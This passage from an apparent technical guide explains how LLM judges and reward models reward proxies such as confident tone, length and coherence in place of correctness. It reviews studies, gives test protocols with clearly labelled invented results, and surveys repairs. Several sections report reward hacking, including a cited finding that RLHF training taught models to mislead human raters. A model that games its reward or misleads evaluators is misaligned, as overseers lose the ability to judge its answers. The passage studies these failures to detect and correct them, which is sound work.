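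A judge can also apply the rule correctly to the wrong scores. For 23 pairs of real responses, four people agreed that each response was better than the other on at least one criterion. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid answers, even with the rule in the prompt. Each verdict followed from the model's own scores on the criteria, so the disagreement with people came from those scores.

### Failed to assess, or failed to report?

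A judge that gives a bad summary a high score may have failed to detect the summary's faults, or it may have detected them without this affecting the score. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of the second possibility in two models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes while processing text.

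Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 scored 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. Haldar and colleagues recorded the activations just before each score and used a sparse autoencoder to break them into simpler features. They selected features that were active more often for summaries that experts had rated highly than for those rated poorly, or the reverse. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the experts' ratings from a few dozen of these features.

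The table shows agreement with the experts on 320 summaries set aside for testing. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for systematic disagreement.

| Criterion | Gemma 3 score | Gemma 3 probe | Qwen 3.5 score | Qwen 3.5 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | .500 | .681 | .590 | .683 |
| Consistency with the article | .639 | .557 | .532 | .694 |
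| Fluency | −.419 | .558 | −.106 | .600 |
| Relevance | .480 | .538 | .521 | .592 |

The probes did better in seven of the eight comparisons, though the differences for relevance could be due to chance. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on the experts' ratings and the judges weren't. Haldar and colleagues therefore trained a probe on the judge's scoring output. This improved agreement, but not to the level of the probes trained on activations.

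The judges' apparent failure on fluency has other possible explanations. The prompt told the judges to look for formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case, so the judges may have marked them down as instructed. Alpha also treats consistently harsh scores as disagreement, even if they rank the summaries correctly. Chehbouni and colleagues found that studies using this collection of summaries define fluency in different ways, and one doesn't define it at all, so the judges and the experts may have been answering different questions.

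A model can also have the information needed for a judgment without having made that judgment. A nurse's notes may contain every symptom a doctor needs to diagnose pneumonia, even if the nurse never considered pneumonia. A probe could likewise combine signals that the model never combined. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the judges use these features when scoring. Researchers could test this by changing the features directly and seeing whether the scores change.

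The results suggest that these judges form more than a single general impression of a summary. When Haldar and colleagues selected features for the same criterion from two halves of the data, the average overlap was .86 for Gemma 3 and .83 for Qwen 3.5, compared with .62 and .40 for different criteria.

The probes show that useful information was available, but not whether the judge had assessed the target. A tester without access to the activations can get some evidence by asking the judge the original question. If the judge gives the right dose but approves a confident reply with the wrong dose, it failed to use information it had. If it can't give the right dose, it probably couldn't have assessed the reply without help.

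### A protocol for one grader

Suppose a pharmacy wants an LLM judge to check its chatbot's answers about maximum drug doses, and suspects that the judge favours a confident tone. Answers about doses are convenient to test because official labels provide the reference answers.

A target such as depth would need human reference ratings, and the pharmacy would have to decide whose standards to use. Pan and colleagues found that a rule based on a person's own criterion scores contradicted that person's overall choice 0.6% of the time. When they used the average of three other people's scores instead, the rule contradicted the person's choice 28.8% of the time.

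**Write the prompts.** The target prompt is:

> A patient asked: "[question]" The assistant replied: "[reply]" Is the dose in this reply correct? Answer yes or no.

The proxy prompt is:

> A patient asked: "[question]" The assistant replied: "[reply]" Does this reply sound confident? Answer yes or no.

Each question also needs a second wording, such as "Does the dose in this reply match the official label?" for the hard question and "Does the writer of this reply sound sure?" for the easy one.

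The tester collects 200 questions about doses and finds the correct dose and a plausible wrong dose for each. Each dose goes into three replies that differ only in their opening words: "I'm certain that", "To answer your question," or "I'm not sure, but I think". That makes 1,200 replies, including 400 conflict items (200 correct but hesitant, and 200 wrong but confident).

Each request starts a fresh conversation with the settings the pharmacy plans to use. The order of "yes" and "no" varies between questions but stays the same for all requests about one question.

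| Request | Number |
|---|---|
| Is the dose correct? (1,200 replies, two wordings) | 2,400 |
| Does the reply sound confident? (1,200 replies, two wordings) | 2,400 |
| The patient's question alone, asked twice | 400 |
| Exact repeats of a tenth of the first two kinds | 480 |
| **Total** | **5,680** |

**Compare the answers.** Every dose appears equally often in each tone, so a judge that checks only the dose should approve confident and hesitant replies equally often. The main measure is:

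tone effect = approval rate for confident replies − approval rate for hesitant replies

The tester calculates a 95% interval by resampling the 200 questions, keeping all six replies to each question together. If changing the tone altered 20% of verdicts but favoured neither tone overall, the interval would extend about 4 points either side of zero. The tester also calculates the correlation between the judge's verdicts and its own answers about tone, to check whether the verdicts follow those answers.

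The tester applies the decision rule separately to each wording and calls the overall result undecided if the two results differ. A margin of 8 percentage points is roughly equivalent to the default margin of .10 for correlations.

- The result is positive if the whole interval is above 8 points and the judge makes more errors in both conflict groups than on neutral replies with the same doses.
- It is negative if the whole interval is between −8 and 8 points and the judge identifies the tone reliably.
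- Any other result is undecided.

Here are some invented results for the first wording, showing how many of the 200 replies in each group the judge approved:

| | Confident | Neutral | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct dose** | 186 | 170 | 128 |
| **Wrong dose** | 74 | 44 | 22 |

The judge approved 65% of confident replies and 37.5% of hesitant ones, a tone effect of 27.5 points (interval about 23 to 32). Compared with neutral wording, it rejected 42 more correct replies when they sounded hesitant and approved 30 more wrong replies when they sounded confident. The dose still affected its verdicts, since it approved far more correct replies than wrong ones in every tone. The result is positive if the second wording gives similar figures.

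Suppose the judge identified the tone correctly 97% of the time. It was right about the dose in 81.5% of neutral replies, so tone would be the easier question. Suppose also that for 95 of its 146 errors on the conflict items, the judge gave the right dose when asked the patient's question directly. It would then have known the right dose in most of the cases it got wrong.

Before calling this question substitution, the tester should repeat the conflict items with the coin-toss line to check whether the judge was using tone as evidence about the dose.

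Either way, the pharmacy shouldn't use this judge with the current prompt. It could add the official dose to the prompt, repeat the test on 200 new questions, and use the judge only if the new test finds no effect of tone and the judge's error rate is acceptable. If tone still affects the verdicts, the judge could copy the dose from each reply, and ordinary software could compare it with the label.

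## Testing reward models

An LLM judge follows instructions, so a tester can ask it the proxy question, but most reward models don't take instructions. A scalar reward model receives a prompt and a response and returns one number. If the tester adds "Does this reply sound confident?" to the prompt, the model scores the response as a reply to that longer prompt.

The input doesn't contain the target question either, because that comes from the training labels. Some reward models learn from single responses labelled correct or incorrect, and their score estimates the probability that a response is correct. Others learn from pairs, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

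probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters here, so adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt would not change any prediction. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores on one dataset, but for almost none of the variation in people's ratings. A tester should therefore compare responses to the same prompt instead of pooling raw scores across prompts.

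Generative reward models are an exception because they are language models that write out a verdict, so their prompt can state the question. *Libra* (2025) uses a prompt to evaluate "the correctness of the response", although its scale also covers format and style. A prompt in *CAMEL* (2026) lists five criteria, including accuracy and comprehensiveness, and tells the model to ignore length. A tester can replace the question in such a prompt and run the two-question test as usual. The tester first needs to check the model's answers to the proxy question, because training on one kind of verdict may have made it worse at others.

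### Stand-ins for the proxy answer

For a scalar model, the tester needs something else to use as H, the answer to the proxy question. The simplest option is to measure a surface feature directly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. Counts are exact and easy to compute, but they may not capture what the model responds to. For instance, a model might react to padding, which a character count measures only roughly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models rely on several correlated surface features at once, so it is safer to measure several and put them in the same regression.

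Another model can rate how confident a response sounds, which no simple count captures. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 rate responses from 1 to 10 for how much uncertainty they expressed. This method assumes that the rating model answers the proxy question properly. If it rates wrong answers as less confident because they are wrong, H will partly measure correctness. Rating responses with an edited tone can test for that.

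The tester can also use the reward model's own score with part of the input missing, as in a partial-input baseline. For example, the model could score each response without its prompt, or with a fixed prompt such as "Please respond." This can show that the model uses a shortcut nobody had thought of, but not what the shortcut is. The method assumes that the model gives sensible scores to unusual inputs and that the remaining input doesn't reveal the missing part. The second assumption often fails for mathematics.

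### Ranking solutions without the problem

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models that estimate whether a maths solution is correct. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and two were based on Llama 3.1. Three were process reward models, which score each step of a solution. For these, the researchers used the last step's score.

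Researchers changed the reward model's input in six ways. They removed the problem, swapped it for a different one, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They also cut the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. For the 1.5B model, removing the problem generally changed the scores least. Of the three changes to the problem, random numbers changed the scores most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model's ranking of solutions also stayed closest to the original when the problem was removed.

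The researchers then used the reward models to choose the best of several solutions. The Skywork models chose from 16 solutions by a strong maths model, and the Llama models from 8 by a much weaker one. The table shows the percentage of chosen solutions that were correct, averaged over four benchmarks. (Two of the averages that Xu and colleagues print for the 7B model don't match their benchmark scores, so the table gives recalculated ones.)

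| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama, whole solution | Llama, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the problem | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the solution missing | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of the solution missing | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Solution with a different problem | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
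| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

When the problem was left out of the input, the reward models kept roughly 70% to 95% of the benefit of selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess a solution's coherence rather than its correctness. That would be question substitution, with "Is this solution coherent?" as the proxy.

But a judge of correctness could do well on this test too, because a solution usually restates its problem. A reader of "Ben had 12 pens and gave away 5, so he has 12 − 5 = 7 left" can reconstruct the question and check the arithmetic. A good judge that couldn't see the problem would mainly fail to catch solutions based on a misreading of it.

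A good judge should also react to changed numbers. If Ben now starts with 20 pens, the solution above is wrong and its score should fall. We would therefore expect the large changes in score from a model that checks correctness as well as from one that looks for matching numbers.

The results with a different problem are evidence that these models do not ignore the problem. Given a different problem, a perfect judge would reject every candidate and have to pick at random, so its accuracy would be about the same as with no selection. Three of the four models came close to that. If they had ignored the problem, replacing it would have lowered their accuracy no more than removing it. The 1.5B model may be an exception, since it kept about half the benefit of selection, but that was only one percentage point.

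One result does fit Xu and colleagues' conclusion better. Replacing the problem with a different one changed the 1.5B model's scores less than changing the numbers did, although either change should make nearly every correct solution wrong. The model may ignore an obviously unrelated problem and score the solution by itself. Xu and colleagues measured how far scores moved but not in which direction, so their results can't confirm this.

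### A coherent solution to the wrong problem

A better test would use a conflict item, such as a coherent solution to a slightly different problem. Here are two problems that differ by one word:

- **Problem A:** Maya has 12 pens and Tom has 4 fewer. How many do they have together? (12 + 8 = 20)
- **Problem B:** Maya has 12 pens and Tom has 4 more. How many do they have together? (12 + 16 = 28)

If the tester pairs problem A with the solution to problem B, the response is coherent and uses the right starting numbers but is wrong. A reward model that scores coherence should rate it as highly as the correct solution.

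The tester can score both solutions with both problems and calculate two gaps:

gap A = score of "20" with problem A − score of "28" with problem A

gap B = score of "20" with problem B − score of "28" with problem B

Any constant that the model adds for a particular problem cancels out. The gaps then split into two parts:

response-only part = (gap A + gap B) ÷ 2

problem-dependent part = (gap A − gap B) ÷ 2

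Suppose the gaps are 1.2 and 0.8. The response-only part is 1.0 and the problem-dependent part is 0.2, so the model scores "20" higher for both problems and gets B wrong. If the gaps are 0.6 and −0.4, the response-only part is 0.1 and the problem-dependent part is 0.5, and the model gets both right. A model gets both right only if the problem-dependent part is larger than the absolute value of the response-only part.

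The test also needs correct answers that look incoherent. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes an edit that can produce them by changing only a solution's final answer. Putting the right answer at the end of a wrong solution should raise the score if the score depends on whether the answer is correct, and lower it if the score depends on whether the steps lead to that answer. This item is fair only for models meant to judge the final answer. For a model meant to assess the reasoning, a valid but untidy solution would be better.

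Reward models may well differ on such items. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that one process reward model failed to penalise solutions paired with the wrong question, while another showed the opposite pattern. *EST-PRM* (2026) found that the main weakness varied between process reward models.

### How much of the score depends on the prompt?

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, apply a similar split to ordinary preference data, treating a reward as the sum of a part that depends only on the response and a part that also depends on the prompt. They tested the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B on two datasets. When they replaced the prompts with random ones, the reward gaps between preferred and rejected responses stayed centred near their original values. This suggests that the model was mostly comparing the responses without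 regard to the prompt.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results seem to support the opposite conclusion. Random wrong prompts lowered the scores that their six main reward models gave to responses by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model. Between 88% and 99% of responses scored higher with their own prompt than with any of four wrong ones.

Both results can hold for the same model. If a wrong prompt lowers two responses' scores from 5 and 3 to 1 and −1, each score falls by 4, but the gap between them is still 2. Only the gap matters when a developer uses the model to choose between responses to one prompt. A large drop shows that the model can detect an irrelevant response, but not that it uses the prompt to decide which of two relevant responses is better.

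A stable gap doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut either, because a response that contains a false statement is usually worse whatever the prompt was. QRM-Llama3-8B had also trained on the two datasets, so it may partly have memorised which responses people preferred.

To calculate the response-only part, Mao and colleagues give more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce the two responses. They then look for the number *d* that satisfies:

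weighted average over prompts of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(gap − *d*))) = 1/2

Subtracting *d* leaves the model with no preference on average. For example, if three equally likely prompts give gaps of 2, 1 and 0, *d* is their average, 1, so half of the first prompt's gap comes from the responses alone.

To check that this measure detects a known shortcut, Mao and colleagues built a dataset in which the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs. When they trained a model on it, the response-only gaps quickly came to favour longer responses. They acknowledge that a reward may not be the sum of a response-only part and a prompt-dependent part, so they don't use the prompt-dependent part as a score by itself.

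Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure dependence on the prompt by training a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. They treat a small error as a sign that the response reflects the prompt. On 300 pairs, the decoder favoured a good response over a stylistic rewrite of it up to 87.7% of the time. But it favoured the response people preferred over the one they rejected about half the time, no better than guessing.

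The decoder's error could therefore stand in for the question "Is the response on topic?", but it is a poor measure of correctness. A solution to problem B would probably look on topic for problem A. A refusal of a harmful request can also look off topic. Lu and colleagues switch their measure off during training when the preferred response scores much worse on it than the rejected one.

### Length and style

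Length is the best-studied proxy in reward models. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three preference datasets and compared their scores with the length of the responses:

| Dataset | Correlation of score with length | Agreement with the preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to general questions (WebGPT) | .72 | 61.5% |
| Answers to technical questions (Stack) | .55 | 70% |
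| Conversations (RLCD) | .67 | 80% |

The preferred responses were only slightly more likely to be the longer ones, so the labels alone don't explain such high correlations.

Singhal and colleagues then trained language models to get high scores from these reward models. To see how much of the gain in score came from length, they compared responses of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from writing longer responses.

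They also tried a reward based on length alone. On WebGPT, language models acting as raters preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. These raters may themselves have favoured length. Longer answers can also be more informative, so these results don't show how much of the preference for length was a mistake.

Fein and colleagues separated length from correctness in a test of five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each GSM8K problem, they had a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

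An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance until the correct solution was padded, and then usually scored it higher. Several newer models had the opposite problem and sometimes ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to discourage a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

A simple correlation between score and length would have wrongly suggested that at least one of these newer models favours padding. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B penalised padding in this test, but its scores correlated .27 with length on RewardBench 2, where longer responses may also have been better. Comparing responses to different prompts can also mislead. When Fein and colleagues looked at 64 responses to each prompt in another dataset, the correlation within prompts averaged only .10 in absolute value across the five models.

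Process reward models can have a similar problem within a single solution. *CoLD* (2025) reports that longer steps get higher scores regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

Fein and colleagues also tested hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

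Their strongest evidence of substitution concerns agreement with the user. They kept only the questions where a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The models had ranked the answers correctly without the suggestion, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the errors.

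Some proxies would be hard to put into words. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each response was under one language model compared with others, which roughly captures whether the response reads like that model's writing. The correlations with reward were weak on average, about .1 in size, but every reward model had correlations of .2 to .4 for some language models. A tester who measured only length and formatting would miss these correlations.

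### A protocol for a reward model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a reward model for maths solutions checks the problem, and whether it favours length.

1. **Write the items.** Write 200 pairs of neighbouring problems like the two about Maya and Tom, and a solution to each problem. Give every solution a short and a long version with the same steps and formatting.
2. **Check the labels.** Confirm that each solution is right for its own problem and wrong for the neighbouring one, and that padding hasn't added any errors.
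3. **Score every combination.** Two problems with four solutions each give eight scores per pair, or 1,600 in total. Use the exact input format from the model's documentation. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, removing the marker for the end of the text made four of five models much less sensitive to wrong prompts.
4. **Reword the problems and score again.** A scalar model gives practically the same score each time, so exact repeats reveal little. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated reliabilities of .95 to .99 from three rewordings of each prompt.
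5. **Compare solutions to the same problem.** Count how often the correct solution scores higher, separately for each combination of lengths.

These are invented results for the 400 problems:

| Solutions compared | Correct solution scored higher |
|---|---|
| Both short | 340 (85%) |
| Both long | 332 (83%) |
| Correct one long, wrong one short | 372 (93%) |
| Correct one short, wrong one long | 244 (61%) |

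The first two rows show whether the model uses the problem. A model that scored only the solution would prefer the same solution for both problems in a pair, so it would be right exactly half the time. This model is right 85% of the time, so it must be using the problem in most cases.

The other two rows measure the influence of length:

length effect = accuracy when the correct solution is longer − accuracy when the wrong one is longer

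Here the difference is 93 − 61 = 32 points. The developer can apply the pharmacy's decision rule, with its margin of 8 points, by resampling the 200 pairs of problems. For a positive result, accuracy must also be lower when the wrong solution is longer than when the lengths match. Some reward models give higher scores to shorter solutions, so an interval entirely below −8 points also counts as positive if accuracy is lower when the correct solution is longer than when the lengths match.

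The developer can test other proxies by replacing length with formatting, hedging or agreement with the user. Where pairs are harder to write from scratch, the developer can use existing ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses the hard pairs from RM-Bench and seven sets from JudgeBiasBench, which cover features such as assertiveness, sycophancy and an appeal to authority. It also introduces Arena-StyleConflict, a collection of pairs in which people voted against the longer or more heavily formatted response. Votes are less reliable than a checked solution, and choosing pairs because the vote went against style may also select some careless votes. The developer should therefore have new raters judge a sample of those pairs before counting the reward model's disagreements as errors.

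## What substitution does to reward model training, and the repairs

Suppose a company pays people to compare two answers about a drug dose and pick the more accurate one. A rater who can't easily check the dose picks the answer that sounds more confident. The company records this as a vote for accuracy, with no sign that the rater judged by tone. A reward model trained on many such votes will tend to give confident answers higher scores. A chatbot trained to earn those scores will then sound confident more often, whether or not its doses are right.

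### What raters respond to

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran something close to a two-question test on raters. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some sound cautious and others authoritative. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in each text, and separate groups rated its assertiveness and its overall quality. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 texts for errors themselves. The table shows how many texts contained factual errors according to the crowdworkers and according to the researchers, excluding refusals.

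| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, although they had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers found more errors in those texts than in texts with either of the other two tones.

The researchers' percentages seem to come from only about 50 to 60 texts per tone, with 6, 12 and 14 errors, so they are imprecise. The hidden instructions also changed more than the tone, since cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The EMBER study avoided that problem by editing the tone of finished answers, and its human judges were almost equally accurate whatever the tone. A confident tone therefore doesn't always mislead raters, and a developer has to test the raters it will use.

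Hosking and colleagues also found signs of a halo effect. They showed raters some texts that the same model had written for a different request. These texts were irrelevant to the request shown, but no more likely to be false. Raters marked more factual errors in them anyway, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request.

Experts who can open the sources may rely less on appearances. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between cited answers to scientific questions. An answer whose citations were one standard deviation more diverse than its rival's was 1.8 percentage points more likely to be chosen, and an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 points less likely. Length had no clear effect. For four LLM judges, which couldn't open the sources, the effect of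 diversity was 5.2 to 7.5 points. A developer who replaces experts with LLM judges may therefore get labels that depend more on how the citations look.

Asking raters to explain their choices is not a reliable way to find their proxies, because even a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between chatbot replies and then justify each choice. On four trials per person, the justification page showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. People failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the reply they had rejected. The swaps came after people had chosen, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how many labels are wrong.

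### From votes to reward model

Adding raters doesn't remove errors that most of them share. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent ratings leaned in one direction, so they didn't average out.

A reward model can also exaggerate patterns in the votes it is trained on. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, and compared people's choices with those of reward models. On average, having more of a feature correlated −.12 with being chosen by people and +.36 with being chosen by a reward model. For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the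 majority human choice on more than half of the pairs.

However, the reward models preferred lists about as often as people did. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one response had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time.

Ordinary accuracy checks can miss bad labels. When Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random 10% of training pairs, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Swapping half the pairs removes all information about which response people preferred. Accuracy then fell to chance, but the correlation between score and response length rose from .16 to .39, so the reward model was not neutral about length.

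### Why selection widens the gap

Suppose a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses to one prompt. If reward and true quality are on standard scales, with a correlation of *r* and a straight-line relationship:

quality = *r* × reward + everything else

"Everything else" averages zero whatever the reward is. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal curve is 1.77 SDs above average, so the chosen response gains 1.77 SDs in reward but only *r* × 1.77 in quality. With *r* = .3, that is .53. Choosing from more responses increases both gains, but also the gap between them:

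| Responses to choose from | Gain in reward | Gain in quality if *r* = .3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |

The same formula shows how much selection favours a proxy. The scores from the invented judge of drug-dose answers correlated .45 with correctness and .80 with confidence. If those correlations hold among answers to the same question, the answer it scores highest out of 16 will be .79 SDs more correct than average but sound 1.41 SDs more confident.

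The calculation assumes that rewards follow a normal curve, that the 16 responses are independent, and that *r* stays the same as the reward rises. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Suppose a reward model gives one point for a correct answer and one point for every 200 words. If answers range from 100 to 200 words, length changes the score by at most half a point, so a correct answer always beats a wrong one. If they range from 100 to 700 words, length can change the score by three points, and a long wrong answer can beat a short correct one. This lowers *r*, even though the reward model is the same, because the answers vary more in length.

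Training can cause this by changing which responses the chatbot writes. It can also use up the easy improvements in quality, leaving the proxy as the main way to raise the reward. If *r* stayed positive and constant, quality would keep rising slowly, but in practice it can fall.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B to satisfy lists of medical criteria, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. GPT-4o-mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then both scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions throughout training. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31% after about 240 steps and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger grader's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger grader makes mistakes too, but a constant bias in either grader couldn't make the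 two scores move in opposite directions.

The raters' accuracy can also fall. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human feedback raised people's approval of a model's answers but barely improved the answers' correctness. People's error rate in judging the answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5% in one question-answering experiment and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks. A developer who buys a second round of labels after training may therefore get less accurate ones, even if the raters are just as careful.

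### Narrower questions for raters

The first repair is to replace the question "Which response is better?" with separate questions about accuracy, relevance and tone. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, legal annotators first write criteria based on a reference answer. Annotators then check each pair of responses against those criteria, and the test set includes only the pairs on which the annotators and an automatic score agree.

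There is some evidence that specific questions direct attention to errors. In Hosking and colleagues' study, overall quality scores correlated more strongly with errors when the raters had just checked for errors. But part of that increase may come from raters trying to be consistent with their earlier answers.

Naming the criterion isn't enough if raters still can't assess it easily. The crowdworkers who missed so many errors in authoritative texts were asked specifically about factual errors, though their form also covered other faults. Giving each rater one criterion and the relevant source would address both problems. None of these studies measures how much that would improve a reward model.

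### Conflict pairs and edited pairs

Another repair leaves the existing votes alone and adds training pairs in which the proxy gives the wrong answer. For a reward model that favours confidence, the developer could use four kinds of pair:

| Pair | Label | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and hesitant, wrong and confident | First is better | Confidence doesn't make up for a wrong dose |
| Correct and confident, wrong and hesitant | First is better | Hesitation isn't a merit in itself |
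| Right dose, wrong dose, same wording | First is better | The dose matters |
| Same dose, confident and hesitant | Tie | Tone doesn't matter |

The first row contains the conflict pairs. A reward model could get all of them right by preferring hesitant answers, so the second row is also necessary. The last two rows isolate one cause at a time, which makes the model less likely to learn the wrong rule.

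Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a version of this repair. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the response people had rejected. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

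Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), but only 3.4 points for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. The reward models had already favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often than people did.

The design may have contributed to this, because the feature was in the worse response in every edited pair. A reward model could therefore do well by penalising the feature wherever it appeared. Pairs like those in the second row of the table would discourage that. The smaller changes are uncertain, because the test had only 100 queries per feature.

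### Penalties for known proxies

A developer who knows the proxy can subtract it from the reward. A length penalty, for example, might be:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

A larger λ penalises length more heavily. *Reward Bias Substitution* tests this penalty on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with four training runs at each of three values of λ. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's expressed confidence rose from .80 to .84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from .56 to .41. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the repair worked.

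The researchers think the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes words, and so pushed the model from one proxy to another. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work things out, so overconfidence may not have caused all of the lost accuracy. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, try to estimate the raters' bias instead of choosing a penalty. Their method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If response A is long and response B is short, they assume:

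probability that raters prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(quality of A − quality of B + θ)))

The extra term θ represents the raters' bias towards length. Training estimates θ along with the chatbot's own preferences, and the developer then discards θ. Ideally, θ accounts for the votes that length explains, and the chatbot learns from the rest.

They tested this on votes from 227 real raters, who preferred the longer response about 73% of the time when one was at least one and a half times as long as the other. These are the results for a very small model:

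| Training method | Average tokens | Length gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – |
| Ordinary DPO | 385 | .126 |
| DPO with a shared bias term | 341 | .019 |
| DPO with a length penalty (R-DPO) | 311 | −.040 |
| DPO with a different length correction (SamPO) | 421 | .088 |

The length gap is how much better the trained model predicts raters' votes when the responses differ in length than when they don't. A gap near zero suggests that the model isn't relying on length. The bias term removed about half of the added length and most of the gap. The penalty removed more length but made the gap negative because the model had begun to favour shorter responses. At its originally published strength, the same penalty led the model to use more formatting in place of length. Answers fell to 138 tokens, and the share with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary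 DPO.

No number of votes can show whether long responses are better or all the raters overrate them, because adding 1 to the quality of every long response and subtracting 1 from the bias term θ leaves the formula's predicted votes unchanged. By default, the method keeps the length preference that the model had before training. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgments from raters known to be unbiased, and a two-question test with reference answers could help find such raters.

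A penalty can also pass a check because the developer fitted it to the same data. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-examines a published correction that cut the average correlation between reward and length from .316 to .037 across all responses. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four of the newer reward models tended to score shorter ones higher after the correction, and three had a stronger correlation with length than before. None of the 30 published repairs the paper surveys came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it.

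### Rubrics as rewards

Rubric-based rewards replace one overall score with an LLM judge's verdicts on separate criteria, such as "states the maximum daily dose". This makes the target more explicit and can greatly reduce the influence of style. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) generates criteria by identifying what distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, its best system chose correctly 83.4% of the time, compared with 45% to 54% for five scalar reward models.

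Not all of that advantage comes from the rubrics, because a model that writes out its reasoning without a rubric scored 76.1%. The method also keeps a rubric only if applying it reproduces the original preference label. If raters chose the longer response because of its length, this filter could favour a rubric that rewards length under another name, such as "comprehensive".

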